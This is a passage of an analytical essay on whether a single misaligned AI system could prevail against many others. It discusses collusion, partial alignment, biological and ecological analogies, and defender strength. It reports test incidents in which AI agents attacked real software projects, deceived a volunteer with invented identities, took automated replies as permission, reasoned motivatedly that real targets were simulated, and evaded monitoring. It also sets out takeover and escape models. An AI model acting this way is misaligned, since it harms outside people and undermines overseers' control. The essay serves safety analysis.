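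Karnofsky concludes that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if the AIs had different goals from humans and cooperated with each other. The outcome would then depend on the AIs' numbers and resources compared with those of humans. He asks readers to assume that cooperation, so his argument addresses how strong a coalition could be but not whether one would form. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that his picture leaves out geopolitics. It expects countries to compete viciously for chips and territory, which would make any prediction difficult. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky lists using AIs to criticise and supervise each other among his reasons for hope.

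He also warns that having few AIs might be worse. If people used only a tiny share of the world's computers for AI, one escaped copy could hack or rent the rest and multiply with little competition. He quotes Shulman, who describes that world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Other AIs therefore make a lone rogue's task harder just by using the computers it would need.

### Why the coalition might not form

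Misaligned systems with different aims would also threaten each other. If one wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with pencils, they can't both succeed. A new version of a model with slightly different aims would be a rival to the old version. A system that waits grows stronger, but more rivals appear in the meantime.

Sceptics of AI takeover sometimes model a system's chance of taking over as its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of equally strong systems that would fight over what was left. Suppose the chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of systems starts at one and grows by half every year. The system does best to wait nearly seven years. By then it is certain to defeat humanity, but there are about 15 systems, so its chance of taking over is about 7%. If the two growth rates are swapped, its chance of taking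 over falls from the start, so it should attack at once, with a 1% chance of success. A series of failed attacks would then at least warn people.

Rival AI systems would also have reasons to betray each other. One could gain people's trust by exposing another's plot. A system that needed living humans would have to stop any plan to kill them all. If any system came close to winning, the others might help humans defeat it.

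An alliance could also collapse because its members feared a first strike. Suppose two AIs each have a 50% chance of final victory if both wait. If only one strikes, it has a 51% chance and its victim 10%, and if both strike, each has 20%. Whatever the other does, each improves its odds by striking. But striking a partner that waits adds only one percentage point, and the attacker's chance would fall to 20% if the partner could see the strike coming and strike back. Peace also looks better in the earlier model. Each of the 15 systems could take a fifteenth of everything, which is worth as much as a 7% chance of getting it all, and avoid the damage of a war. So conflicting aims don't rule out a coalition if AIs can enforce their agreements.

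Christiano doubts that early AIs could cooperate by reading each other's code. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's list, he writes that they will probably be so messy that they can judge each other only by behaviour, using the same tools and reasoning as humans. He adds that developers need not rely on the AIs' existing incentives, because they can train an AI to raise convincing objections to another AI's proposals, so that training selects whichever system competes best. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires both that AIs would cooperate and that training them to compete would not work as a check. The second is easier to believe when people cannot understand the proposals, because they can reward only the objections they are able to judge.

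Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, sees several obstacles to AIs merging. Dai's method combines utility functions, formulas that score every possible outcome, but an AI's values will probably not fit such a formula completely. A neural network has no line of code that specifies its goals. An AI might also deceive its partner about which code it was running. A jointly built successor would avoid some of these problems, but if it were also a neural network, both AIs would have to work out its real goals.

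McCluskey expects little cooperation of this kind while AIs are at roughly human level. He reasons that evolution selected humans heavily for the ability to understand each other, and developers will probably put less weight on that skill in AIs. He is unsure what people would do with the extra time this gives them. Once AIs become better at cooperating with each other than with humans, he thinks checks and balances among them would at best leave people in a precarious position. He compares it to the position of cats, which have trained humans to feed them and take them to the vet but have no say when humans agree to spay them.

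If AI systems' ability to coordinate improves gradually, people may notice and respond before it becomes dangerous. This is more reassuring about merging than about ordinary plotting, which needs no special tools. Human conspirators cooperate without reading each other's minds, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated by exchanging messages.

Developers can make it harder for AI systems to collude. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can readily avoid collusion among AIs that only answer questions. In McCluskey's summary, Drexler would ask several different systems for proposals and have varied critics examine them. Each system would keep no memory from one problem to the next and know little beyond its own task. Any one critic could expose a plot. If ten critics each independently had a 90% chance of keeping quiet,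 all ten would keep quiet only 35% of the time, though critics with a common flaw would not be independent. McCluskey thinks the costs are affordable but doubts that typical developers would pay them unless concern about collusion were widespread. He gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of giving people enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

### Numbers and deals

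If the coalition argument is right, the number of misaligned systems matters less than whether they can cooperate. Suppose there are ten equally strong systems, three of them misaligned with different aims, and the offence-defence ratio is 3, meaning that it takes three defenders to stop one attacker. If the three cannot cooperate, and each would lose out if another won, the first to rebel faces nine opponents when three would be enough to stop it. If the three form an alliance, stopping them takes nine defenders, and only seven systems remain. Six misaligned systems that could never cooperate might be less dangerous than this alliance of three.

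If one system is misaligned and nine are aligned, the misaligned system has no other system to make a deal with. The possibility of a coalition then adds nothing to the danger, unless some of the nine only appear to be aligned.

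## Whether AI systems can be sorted into aligned and misaligned

In the arguments so far, every AI system is either misaligned and will attack if it can, or aligned and will help protect people. The fourth response to the one-rogue argument is that hardly any real system fits either description. In this section, a system is a model with all its copies. A system may share its users' aims only partly, or only in some situations. It may behave well in nearly all its runs and badly in a few. A bad aim that appears in one run may end with that run or persist after it.

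### Aims that match only in part

Shulman's scenario of a joint takeover assumed that every AI wanted one. Later in the same interview, when Patel asked what partial alignment would look like, Shulman answered that AIs could be more or less willing to take the steps that lead to a takeover, and might take them in many situations or only a few. For example, training might give an AI a strong aversion to lying but leave it wanting a different future from the one its users want. It would not pursue that future if doing so meant lying to them.

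He thinks rules like this are easier to train than good overall aims, because a trainer can see fairly quickly whether an AI lied or stole, but it is very hard to tell whether its actions had good consequences for the world. The rule also need not match the values of the AI's makers. People who tolerate a little manipulation in a good cause may still want an AI that avoids it, because that makes its work easier to check.

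Shulman's partly aligned AI would still be dangerous. If it could take over by pressing a button, it would press it. But a real takeover has stages, such as hacking servers and deceiving staff, and an AI that refuses to do one of these things has fewer plans to choose from. People could then get more work out of it, including work on alignment, before it was strong enough to get past their defences. Shulman admits that adding prohibitions is partly a matter of closing loopholes. A prohibition fails if the AI finds a plan that obeys it until the AI can remove it by retraining itself, though an AI that dislikes lying may want to keep that dislike.

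Patel thought people were in much the same position, since nobody fully shares anyone else's aims, yet employees who dislike their boss don't kill him. Shulman replied that inner prohibitions explain only part of this, because any one person is outnumbered and can't copy themselves as an AI can. Even a dictator needs a large coalition. Human moral feelings developed under those conditions, in groups that banded together to kill their most violent members. An AI's prohibitions might have to hold without such pressure from others, although a rogue copy surrounded by equally strong systems would still face some of it.

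Shulman's AI is misaligned by definition, since its goal is a future that its users would reject. Anyone who judged it by its conduct would call it aligned until it found the button.

### The same model in different situations

Instructions and surroundings can change how a model behaves while its weights stay the same. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how 12 features of an AI's environment affected the chance that it would do something unsanctioned. The features with the largest effects included the goal in its instructions, a conflict between goals, and a plain instruction not to act in ways that people would disapprove of. Telling the model to act independently, or not to, also made a large difference.

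A developer can make misbehaviour less likely by writing careful instructions, but it is harder to certify the model as aligned, because other users will write different instructions. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports a criticism of earlier tests, that testers find bad behaviour by deliberately searching for it. A high rate of misbehaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

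Which of two models behaves better can even depend on the situation. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. The figures in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* support this. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 of the more serious flags and Sol received 73. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, it searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

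AISI tested the same two models before Astra's release and got the opposite ranking. It gave them a simulated security test that could harm no real computers, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks involved planting harmful code in software that other people would use, and Astra invented false identities to deceive the developers. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local machines were in scope.

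Someone choosing one of the two models as a defending system would pick Astra based on OpenAI's figures but Sol based on AISI's. The results are compatible because OpenAI's test covered mostly ordinary work, while AISI's was a hacking task without filters. AISI's main caveat is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation, but AISI still thinks Astra might attempt the same things outside one.

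Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while the two older models never asked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking suggests that Astra had some regard for its users' wishes, but it did not fully respect them, because it sometimes accepted that answer as permission.

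### Good runs and bad runs

In July 2026 AISI saw similar behaviour outside a simulation. The *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated company networks. AISI had given them access to the real internet, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

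The 10 bad runs were 8% of the total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong in nine of its 43 runs (21%), Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Most of the trouble came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so the nine runs are not independent failures.

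The set-up explains part of the behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to succeed.

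Bad runs can also be very rare yet concentrated in one setting. After its models had broken into real organisations during other tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing of similar severity. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, in which the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access but a configuration error had connected it.

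How many models count as misaligned depends on how badly a model has to behave in a run to qualify. AISI says a model is cheating when it leaves the scope of a hacking task or breaks the rules, and an automated monitor checks each run for this. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, though nobody had prompted the models to cheat. If one lapse were enough to make a model misaligned, there might be almost no aligned models.

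### Whether a bad aim lasts

A model can fail consistently, making the same wrong choice each time, or incoherently, doing unrelated things from run to run. An incoherent system can do damage but would struggle to carry out a plan that took months. The July incident looks incoherent when judged by its runs, since most of Mythos 5's runs contained nothing unsanctioned, but later experiments make it look more consistent.

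Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the transcript of the July attack. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. If Mythos 5 rarely reaches such a point, its runs will usually look fine, even though it usually attacks when it gets there. The 83% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 gets into such a situation, because Anthropic was studying a run already known to have gone wrong.

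According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI ran its own experiments on the incident, giving Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and either letting it continue or asking whether continuing would be harmful. When AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, the model attacked just as often. It would agree that the attack would do harm and then carry it out.

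Mythos 5 gave inconsistent reasons, but it often wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated and never wrongly argued that a simulated one was real. Random mistakes would have gone in both directions. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model carry on with its task. AISI found more motivated reasoning in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models.

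However, the agent's aim in July was to solve the challenge its users had given it. AISI found that it had deceived people in pursuit of that aim, but there is no sign that it wanted power or would have continued after solving the challenge. Deceiving people was a bad way to pursue the task, but it is very different from having a lasting plan to take control.

Shulman gives a reason to think that hidden hostile aims would be hard to keep up. A spy watched every second would have to invent consistent false reasons for everything he did, while an honest person only has to remember the truth. Shulman argues that being trustworthy was often the easiest way for humans to seem trustworthy. Training might similarly make AIs trustworthy if developers punish every visible slip. The argument depends on people being able to see the slips. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitoring of its written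 reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed it to do so.

### A billion runs a day

The arithmetic of the one-rogue argument changes if we count runs instead of systems. If people start a billion runs a day and one in a million goes wrong, there are 1,000 bad runs a day. Most would end with the task or when somebody corrected them. If 1% persisted against correction, there would be 10 a day, and if 1% of those lasted a week, that would be about 36 a year.

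These figures are invented, and the answer changes in proportion to each of them. The failure rate in OpenAI's simulation was much higher, with 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. At a billion runs a day, that would be over 600,000 flagged runs, and the same two 1% filters would leave about 63 a day that lasted a week. But the flagged cases included using a password without authorisation to read office messages, and such runs probably resist correction less often than runs with a hostile aim.

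A week may also be too long a test, because capable systems need less time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network built to resist attack in every run it completed. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model was doing what AISI had asked, AISI had disabled its safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than intended. Still, a bad run might do serious damage within a day. If 5% of the 10 persistent runs lasted a day, there would be about 180 such runs a year instead of 36.

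The average also does not show whether the bad runs share a cause. Defenders could deal with 36 unrelated bad runs spread over a year much more easily than with 36 caused on the same afternoon by one faulty software update.

### Weaker attackers and weaker defenders

The one-rogue argument depends on a system whose hostile aim lasts long enough to matter. If aims vary from run to run, the argument is much weaker, especially for the small copy that hides and grows. A fault that develops during a run is in that copy's working memory and leaves the weights unchanged. If the copy steals the weights and starts new copies, they will behave normally unless it also passes on its aim, for example in written notes, and the new copies accept it. Suppose the aim has to survive 50 handovers. The chance that it survives them all is 0.5% if each succeeds 90% of the time, and 61% if each succeeds 99% of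 the time. In AISI's test, agents used an earlier agent's accounts, which shows that such handovers can happen, though those agents all had the same task anyway.

The replies to the argument are weaker too, because they rely on defenders that are aligned whenever people need them. Occasional random failures would not matter much. If three copies check each other and each independently fails 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. Failures that depend on the situation are worse, because every copy faces the same situation. If each had an 83% chance of failing, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's replays, all three would fail 57% of the time.

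Models are also least tested in situations like emergencies. Fighting a rogue system could be very hard, and AISI thinks very hard tasks make models more likely to break rules. A defending system might shut down a hospital's computers to reach an intruder, or deceive the people it was protecting because they were slow to approve its plan. Christiano's argument about resources can still hold if this happens sometimes, since defenders with 99% of the resources would have far more than the attacker even after wasting a few of them. Such failures are a bigger problem for Barak's argument, in which aligned systems watch the rest, because an attacker has a reason to create any situation in which a monitor fails.

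Deterrence and trade also become less reliable, because a misaligned run that ends within a day has little to lose, and punishing the model afterwards would punish copies that did nothing wrong.

### Why the division may still matter

Someone who sorts systems into aligned and misaligned can argue that, although alignment comes in degrees, all that matters is whether a system would take over if it had the chance. Shulman's partly aligned AI might refuse to lie ten thousand times but would still press the button to take over. For any particular opportunity, then, systems can be divided into those that would take it and those that would not.

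This version of the one-rogue argument requires only that a capable enough system takes a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe in one run, even if it is not always hostile. A model that would take only one such opportunity in a thousand would probably take one eventually if it had enough of them. The number of real opportunities matters more here than the number of models, and it depends on how well people guard weapons, laboratories and data centres.

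The restated argument works best for a single attack that nobody can undo, since one bad decision is enough. It works less well for a campaign that takes months, because the system would have to keep making the same choice, possibly across many runs. That difficulty may shrink as companies train AI agents to work on long tasks without giving up, since this training could also make bad aims last longer.

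Testing whether a system is aligned is difficult because nobody can safely offer it a real chance to take over. Shulman suggests smaller tests, in which an AI could seize control of its own rewards but not take over the world. These would catch a system that seeks control and does not realise it is being tested. They might miss a system that does not seek control but tends to treat real events as simulated, as Mythos 5 often did. Such a system could take over because it had wrongly concluded that the opportunity was part of a test.

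## What cancer, invasive species and lone attackers show

Nobody can yet count how often a rogue AI system succeeds against many aligned ones, so writers often use records of cancer cells in healthy bodies, foreign species on islands, and lone killers in peaceful societies. These comparisons differ in what counts as a system. A cancer cell corresponds to one rogue copy of a model and a species to a model with all its copies, while a lone attacker could correspond to either.

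### One faulty cell among trillions

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), the economist James Miller uses cancer to illustrate how part of a system can turn against the whole. A tumour redirects the body's blood supply to itself and evades the immune system. Miller expects a reward-maximising AI to similarly seize computers and electricity and disable human oversight.

*Thought cancer in autonomous swarms* comes closer to the case of one system among many. It describes hypothetical humanoid robots that can build other robots, and compares each robot to a cell and the monitoring to an immune system. A robot might go wrong because of strange sensor readings, a corrupted blueprint, a process that has run too long without a reset, or an outside attack. The post conjectures that even if the designers aligned the swarm well, one robot will eventually go wrong without the monitors noticing,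 and then multiply.

Cancer is a fitting comparison because it starts inside the body. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) contrasts it with infection, which comes from outside, and describes it as an inevitable failure of cells' ability to work together. A cancer cell loses contact with the signals that keep an organ in shape and reverts to the narrow goals of a single-celled ancestor. The immune system struggles to tell it from healthy cells, as a monitor might struggle to tell a misaligned copy of an AI system from thousands of normal ones.

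A human body has about 30 trillion cells, and one cancerous cell line can kill it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that about one man in nine and one woman in twelve die of cancer. So among ten people, who have about 300 trillion cells between them, roughly one dies because a single cell line escaped the body's defenses. The rest of their faulty cells repaired themselves, self-destructed, were killed by the immune system or never became dangerous.

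A tiny chance of cancer per cell can add up to a large chance per body, but the chance per cell differs between species, so cancer supports the one-rogue argument less strongly than it first appears to. Suppose a whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person, and each cell has the same chance of starting a fatal cancer. If a person has a 90% chance of avoiding one, the whale's chance is 0.9 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or practically zero. Yet whales live long lives. The epidemiologist Richard Peto drew attention to the puzzle in the 1970s by comparing humans with mice, and biologists call it Peto's paradox.

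In *Cancer Risk across Mammals*, Vincze and colleagues (2022) examined records of 110,148 zoo animals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely unrelated to body size. Butler and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *No Evidence for Peto's Paradox in Terrestrial Vertebrates* after finding more tumours in larger species, but even in their data the increase is far from proportional to the number of cells. Elephants offer part of an explanation, since they carry about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans carry one.

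So a large collective can survive if its safeguards improve as it grows. *Thought cancer in autonomous swarms* underrates this when it says the immune system has found no solution to cancer in over 200 million years. However, elephants acquired their safeguards because animals with weaker ones died of cancer and left fewer offspring. That process needed a great many animals, most of them expendable. Humanity has only one civilisation, so it can't improve its safeguards by selecting among survivors.

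The comparison with cancer also makes rogue AI look too easy to contain in one respect. Cancer normally dies with its host, but a copy of an AI model can move between computers. A better match is the facial tumour that has spread among Tasmanian devils since the 1990s. It began in one animal and passes from devil to devil when they bite each other. The tumour cells carry few of the markers that immune cells use to recognise foreign tissue, and the disease has killed well over half of the species. Only a handful of contagious cancers are known, in devils, dogs and some shellfish, whereas a program that can copy itself between computers already has the ability to spread to new hosts.

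*Superintelligence is cancer* imagines bacteria that fear the arrival of a "super-cell", which would grow without limit and eat the rest. Some of them object that no cell could be better than the others at everything, or that a super-cell would trade with them. The pessimists answer that it could eat them instead. But animals today consist of ordinary, limited cells that evolved to cooperate, and cancer kills only some animals. The essay concludes that humanity should compare a superintelligence with a whole civilisation and should invest in better cooperation. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone superior unit always wins, but it doesn't show that those alive when one appears would survive, and the bacteria in the story may well have been eaten.

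Researchers have started to test whether AI agents could police each other as a body polices its cells. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated 100 farms run by AI agents that traded hops and barley to make beer. Each agent had written principles, some of which were instructions to give beer to humans. Agents could not use the beer they gave away to expand, so those that gave less took over more farms. Agents told only to share soon lost out to selfish ones. Alignment lasted longer when agents also refused to trade with partners who did not share.

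The most successful agents relaxed these rules when sharing had become rare, to avoid starving themselves while outnumbered. They gave humans 4,334 units of beer, compared with 3,472 and 3,412 under two stricter sets of rules, but the amount declined over time. Chassang assumed that agents could read each other's principles before trading, which a rogue system would try to prevent. Principles also changed at random throughout the simulation. As with the immune system, enforcement delayed the problem but didn't eliminate it.

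### A newcomer without enemies

Dan Hendrycks, a researcher on AI risk, prefers the comparison with invasive species. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he expects many AI agents to compete in the world, in contrast to an older view that only the AI in the leading laboratory's server room matters. He worries less about a sudden massacre than about humans becoming a second-class species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds that this might happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it.

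In this comparison, the island is the world's economy and computer networks, and the native species are people and their institutions. An invader can displace the natives by using the same food and space better, with no plan or hostility. The comparison fits better the more AI systems and humans need the same things. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) points out that alien life with a completely different niche might settle on Earth without destroying anything.

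Ecologists' best-known estimate of how often introduced species become pests is the "tens rule", which Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed in 1996. They estimated that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become pests, with a range of roughly 5 to 20% at each step. At 10% for each step, one introduced species in a hundred becomes a pest, so ten introductions would produce at least one pest about 10% of the time.

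The tens rule has serious critics. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion Success of Vertebrates in Europe and North America*, followed the fish, mammals and birds that people had carried between the two continents. About half established themselves, and about half of those spread. At that rate of about one in four, the chance that at least one of ten introductions succeeds is 94%. Spreading is easier than becoming a pest, so the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing. Still, the tens rule is not a law of nature, and it gives the lower estimate of risk.

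The 2023 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, counted more than 37,000 species established outside their native ranges and found evidence of harm for more than 3,500 of them, or a little over 9%. The share varied from 6% of plants to 22% of invertebrates. Just 218 species had caused more than 1,200 local extinctions. Invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16%.

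Invasive species can do so much damage because they often leave their enemies behind. At home, a plant lives among fungi, insects and grazing animals that have evolved to eat it. *Release of Invasive Plants from Fungal and Viral Pathogens* (Mitchell and Power, 2003) found that 473 plant species that had moved from Europe to the United States were infected by 84% fewer kinds of fungi there than in Europe. Native species may also have no defence against a predator they have never met. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without any comparable snake.

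An AI system would be new in the same sense, since human bodies, laws and armies developed against other threats. But unlike ecologists dealing with an invasive species, developers are building potential opponents alongside the threat, in the form of other AI systems made with the same methods. They can also study each model before releasing it.

Enemies introduced to control pests have a mixed record, however. In 1950 Australia released a virus against its rabbits that at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. The rabbits then evolved resistance, and milder strains of the virus spread. In 1935 Australians imported cane toads to eat beetles that damaged sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and became a major pest. People who build powerful AI systems to hunt rogue ones run a similar risk if those systems are misaligned too.

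Numbers affect an invader's chances too. Ecologists find that how many animals are released, and how often, is one of the best predictors of whether a species will establish itself. A few individuals may fail to find mates or fend off predators, and then the population shrinks even where a larger one would grow. This is called the strong Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

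Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to rogue AI agents that break into computers in order to start more agents. In each period some agents get shut down, and the rest make a joint attempt to gain more machines. Let p(N) be the chance that N agents succeed, κ the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ the fraction lost. The population grows when

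κ × p(N) > μ

Without cooperation, the chance of success is the same for any number of agents, so a group of a thousand shrinks if one agent alone would. With cooperation, the chance of success, p(N), rises with the number of agents, N, so the same agents can die out in a small group and multiply in a large one. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even, and the population grows only above about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested groups of 16 would see each one shrink and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any scale.

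These parameters are invented, and nobody has measured such a threshold in real systems. The model also assumes that defenders remove the same fraction of agents however many there are, although a large swarm should be easier to notice. If the threshold exists, it helps defenders against a single stray copy, which would have to multiply past the range where populations tend to shrink. But unlike a lone rabbit, an agent can lie idle on a computer for months until it has a better chance.

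Most of the extinctions happened on islands, among species with small ranges and nowhere else to go. Humans live almost everywhere, so the example of Guam's birds may overstate the risk of human extinction, though not of lasting displacement. People can also fight invaders early. IPBES reported that 88% of 1,550 attempts to eradicate invaders on islands had succeeded. Eradication is hardest after a species has spread across a continent, and a rogue system on the open internet would soon be in that position.

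### What one person can do

A lone human attacker can plan, unlike a cancer or an invasive species, and so is the closest of the three analogies to a misaligned AI system. *Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij, 2012) counts 88 lone terrorists in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010, whose 198 attacks killed 123 people, or 0.62 per attack. As with invasive species, the average case is a poor guide to the worst. Two later attackers, in Norway in 2011 and Nice in 2016, each acted on a single day and together killed 163 people, more than Spaaij's 88 killed in four decades.

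Groups have killed far more people at once than lone attackers have. The 19 hijackers of September 2001, who had an organisation behind them, killed nearly 3,000 people, and Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 in Israel on 7 October 2023. Governments have killed millions. A person working alone can do only so much and has a limited range of skills, and recruiting others risks exposing the plan. The few people who want to kill thousands mostly lack the training to do it, and most people with the training have careers and families to lose.

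A rogue system with enough computers to copy itself would escape several of these limits, so the record of lone attackers is a better guide to a stray copy with few resources than to a model with many. But even a very skilled system would still need access to dangerous things. Access can matter more than skill, as it did when a single airline pilot killed 149 other people in 2015.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak uses terrorism to argue that harm gets disproportionately harder to cause as it grows. He writes that killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller ones. If, for example, the effort an attack takes rose with the number of deaths to the power of 1.5, one attack that killed 1,000 people would take ten times as much effort as a hundred attacks that killed ten each. If this pattern held up to the scale of a catastrophe, a rogue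 system would need far more than its share of resources, and defenders would have more chances to notice the preparations.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the record is weak evidence for this. Killing more people may do little for a terrorist's cause, so large attacks may be rare because few people want them. He took Covid-19 as a sign that terrorists who cared only about the number of deaths would have had much more effective strategies. An AI that wanted as many people as possible dead would not share the human attackers' restraint.

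Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that terrorist attacks become about 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in the minimum number of deaths. This pattern would arise if killing many people is difficult, but also if few people want to do it.

The best test would be a group with both the wish to kill on a huge scale and the means to try. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came close to being one. It had money, trained scientists and a leader who preached the end of the world, but its worst attack, in Tokyo in 1995, killed 14 people. This favours Barak, because the sect's failure had little to do with modest aims. But this is only one case, and the sect's scientists made mistakes that a more capable planner might avoid. Greenblatt's objection seems right about the general record, which doesn't show whether attackers were limited by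 what they could do or by what they wanted to do. Barak's claim may still be true, but it needs support from studies of particular threats, which differ in how much they favour the attacker.

The two also disagreed about the top of the scale. Barak guessed that killing 99% of people would be perhaps ten times as hard as killing 90%. Greenblatt guessed about twice as hard, and added that a takeover might need only 90% or less. In his example, a system that starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of everyone else's would then have about twice as much as all its surviving opponents combined. So even if Barak is right that complete extinction is extremely hard, a rogue system could still take over.

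### Looking only at what lasted

Arguments from bodies, ecosystems or societies that have survived dangerous members share a more general problem. A forum writer called eggsyntax points out that the systems we see are mostly those that reached some kind of balance, because the others are gone. People therefore conclude too readily that many strong AIs would also settle into a balance. The examples eggsyntax gives include the lost birds of Guam, the hundreds of cichlid fish species lost from Lake Victoria, and business, where most startups fail.

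This point applies especially to cancer. Every living animal descends from ancestors whose cells cooperated for long enough for the animal to breed. *Superintelligence is cancer* notes that life does not consist of tumours, but any lineage in which tumours killed the animals before they bred would have died out, so we could not observe it today. Human societies have gone through a similar filter, and all of them developed when no single member could kill everyone.

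This selection effect removes a reason for confidence that a world of many AIs would be stable, because the stability of old arrangements is weak evidence about what happens when something new enters them. It doesn't show that such a world would be unstable. Counts of introduced species partly avoid the problem, since they follow newcomers from arrival. But they have the opposite weakness, because failed introductions can easily go unrecorded, which makes newcomers look more successful than they are.

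### Defences that fit the threat

Most faulty cells never do serious harm, and by most estimates the same is true of most introduced species. Most lone attackers kill few people or none. The small number that do enormous damage tend to be those that existing defences were not suited to stop. Tasmanian devils had no safeguards against a tumour that spread from one animal to another, whereas elephants do have safeguards against the cancers that threatened their ancestors. Krueger similarly concluded that the outcome with a rogue AI depends on what the system faces. People have built most of their defences to stop other people, who tire, need accomplices and usually want to survive.

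*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes features of the immune system that AI safeguards could copy. The immune system combines inborn protection against common threats with an ability to learn new ones, and it works throughout the body rather than at a single point. Immune cells activate each other, and the body suppresses those that attack its own tissue. This last feature would matter for AI systems used as defenders, which could do great harm by attacking the hospitals or power stations they were supposed to protect. But the immune system evolved these features in an arms race over countless generations, whereas developers would have to design them.

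Chassang draws practical lessons from antibiotic resistance. Antibiotic doses too weak to stop bacteria favour resistant strains, which can pass their resistance genes to other species. Agents that repeatedly meet weak safeguards could likewise learn to get around them, then pass on the method in files or code. He concludes that a laboratory that runs experiments under poor security puts everyone else at risk. He also suggests keeping some of the strongest models out of general use, as doctors hold back certain antibiotics, so that rogue agents cannot adapt to them in advance.

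Bacteria do not plan ahead, so Chassang also compares rogue agents to insurgents who hide in a larger population. Armies fighting insurgents depend on tips from residents, and he thinks developers should similarly train ordinary AI agents to recognise, document and report misbehaviour by other agents. A rogue copy among thousands of such agents would be more likely to be detected than a cancer cell among neighbours that cannot tell it from a healthy cell.

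Animals' defences against cancer evolved through huge numbers of deaths. People cannot learn from a catastrophe that kills most of them or ends their control, so they would have to learn from tests and from smaller failures, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Those lessons will be useful only if later systems' attacks resemble earlier ones.

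## How large a lead one system would need

A lone attacker can overcome several defenders if it is strong enough, so the argument that one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe depends partly on how far ahead that system would be. The function C, which combines the defenders' separate capabilities into one joint strength, gives a way to work out how large a lead the system would need. In this section, "system" means a model and all its copies, except where the text refers to a single stray copy.

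### Adding up the defenders

Suppose five systems have capabilities of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the strongest goes rogue. If only the best defender counts, the rogue system escapes because 10 exceeds 6, but if the defenders' capabilities add up, their total of 18 is enough to shut it down.

Real defenders would probably do worse than a simple sum, because they have to share information and divide up the work. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, an essay on a personal blog, allows for this with a collaboration cost, c. If M defenders work together, their joint strength is

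(the sum of their capabilities) ÷ Mᶜ

At c = 0, a team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. At c = 1, it is their average, so the best defender alone is at least as strong as any team. The defenders can pick whichever team is strongest.

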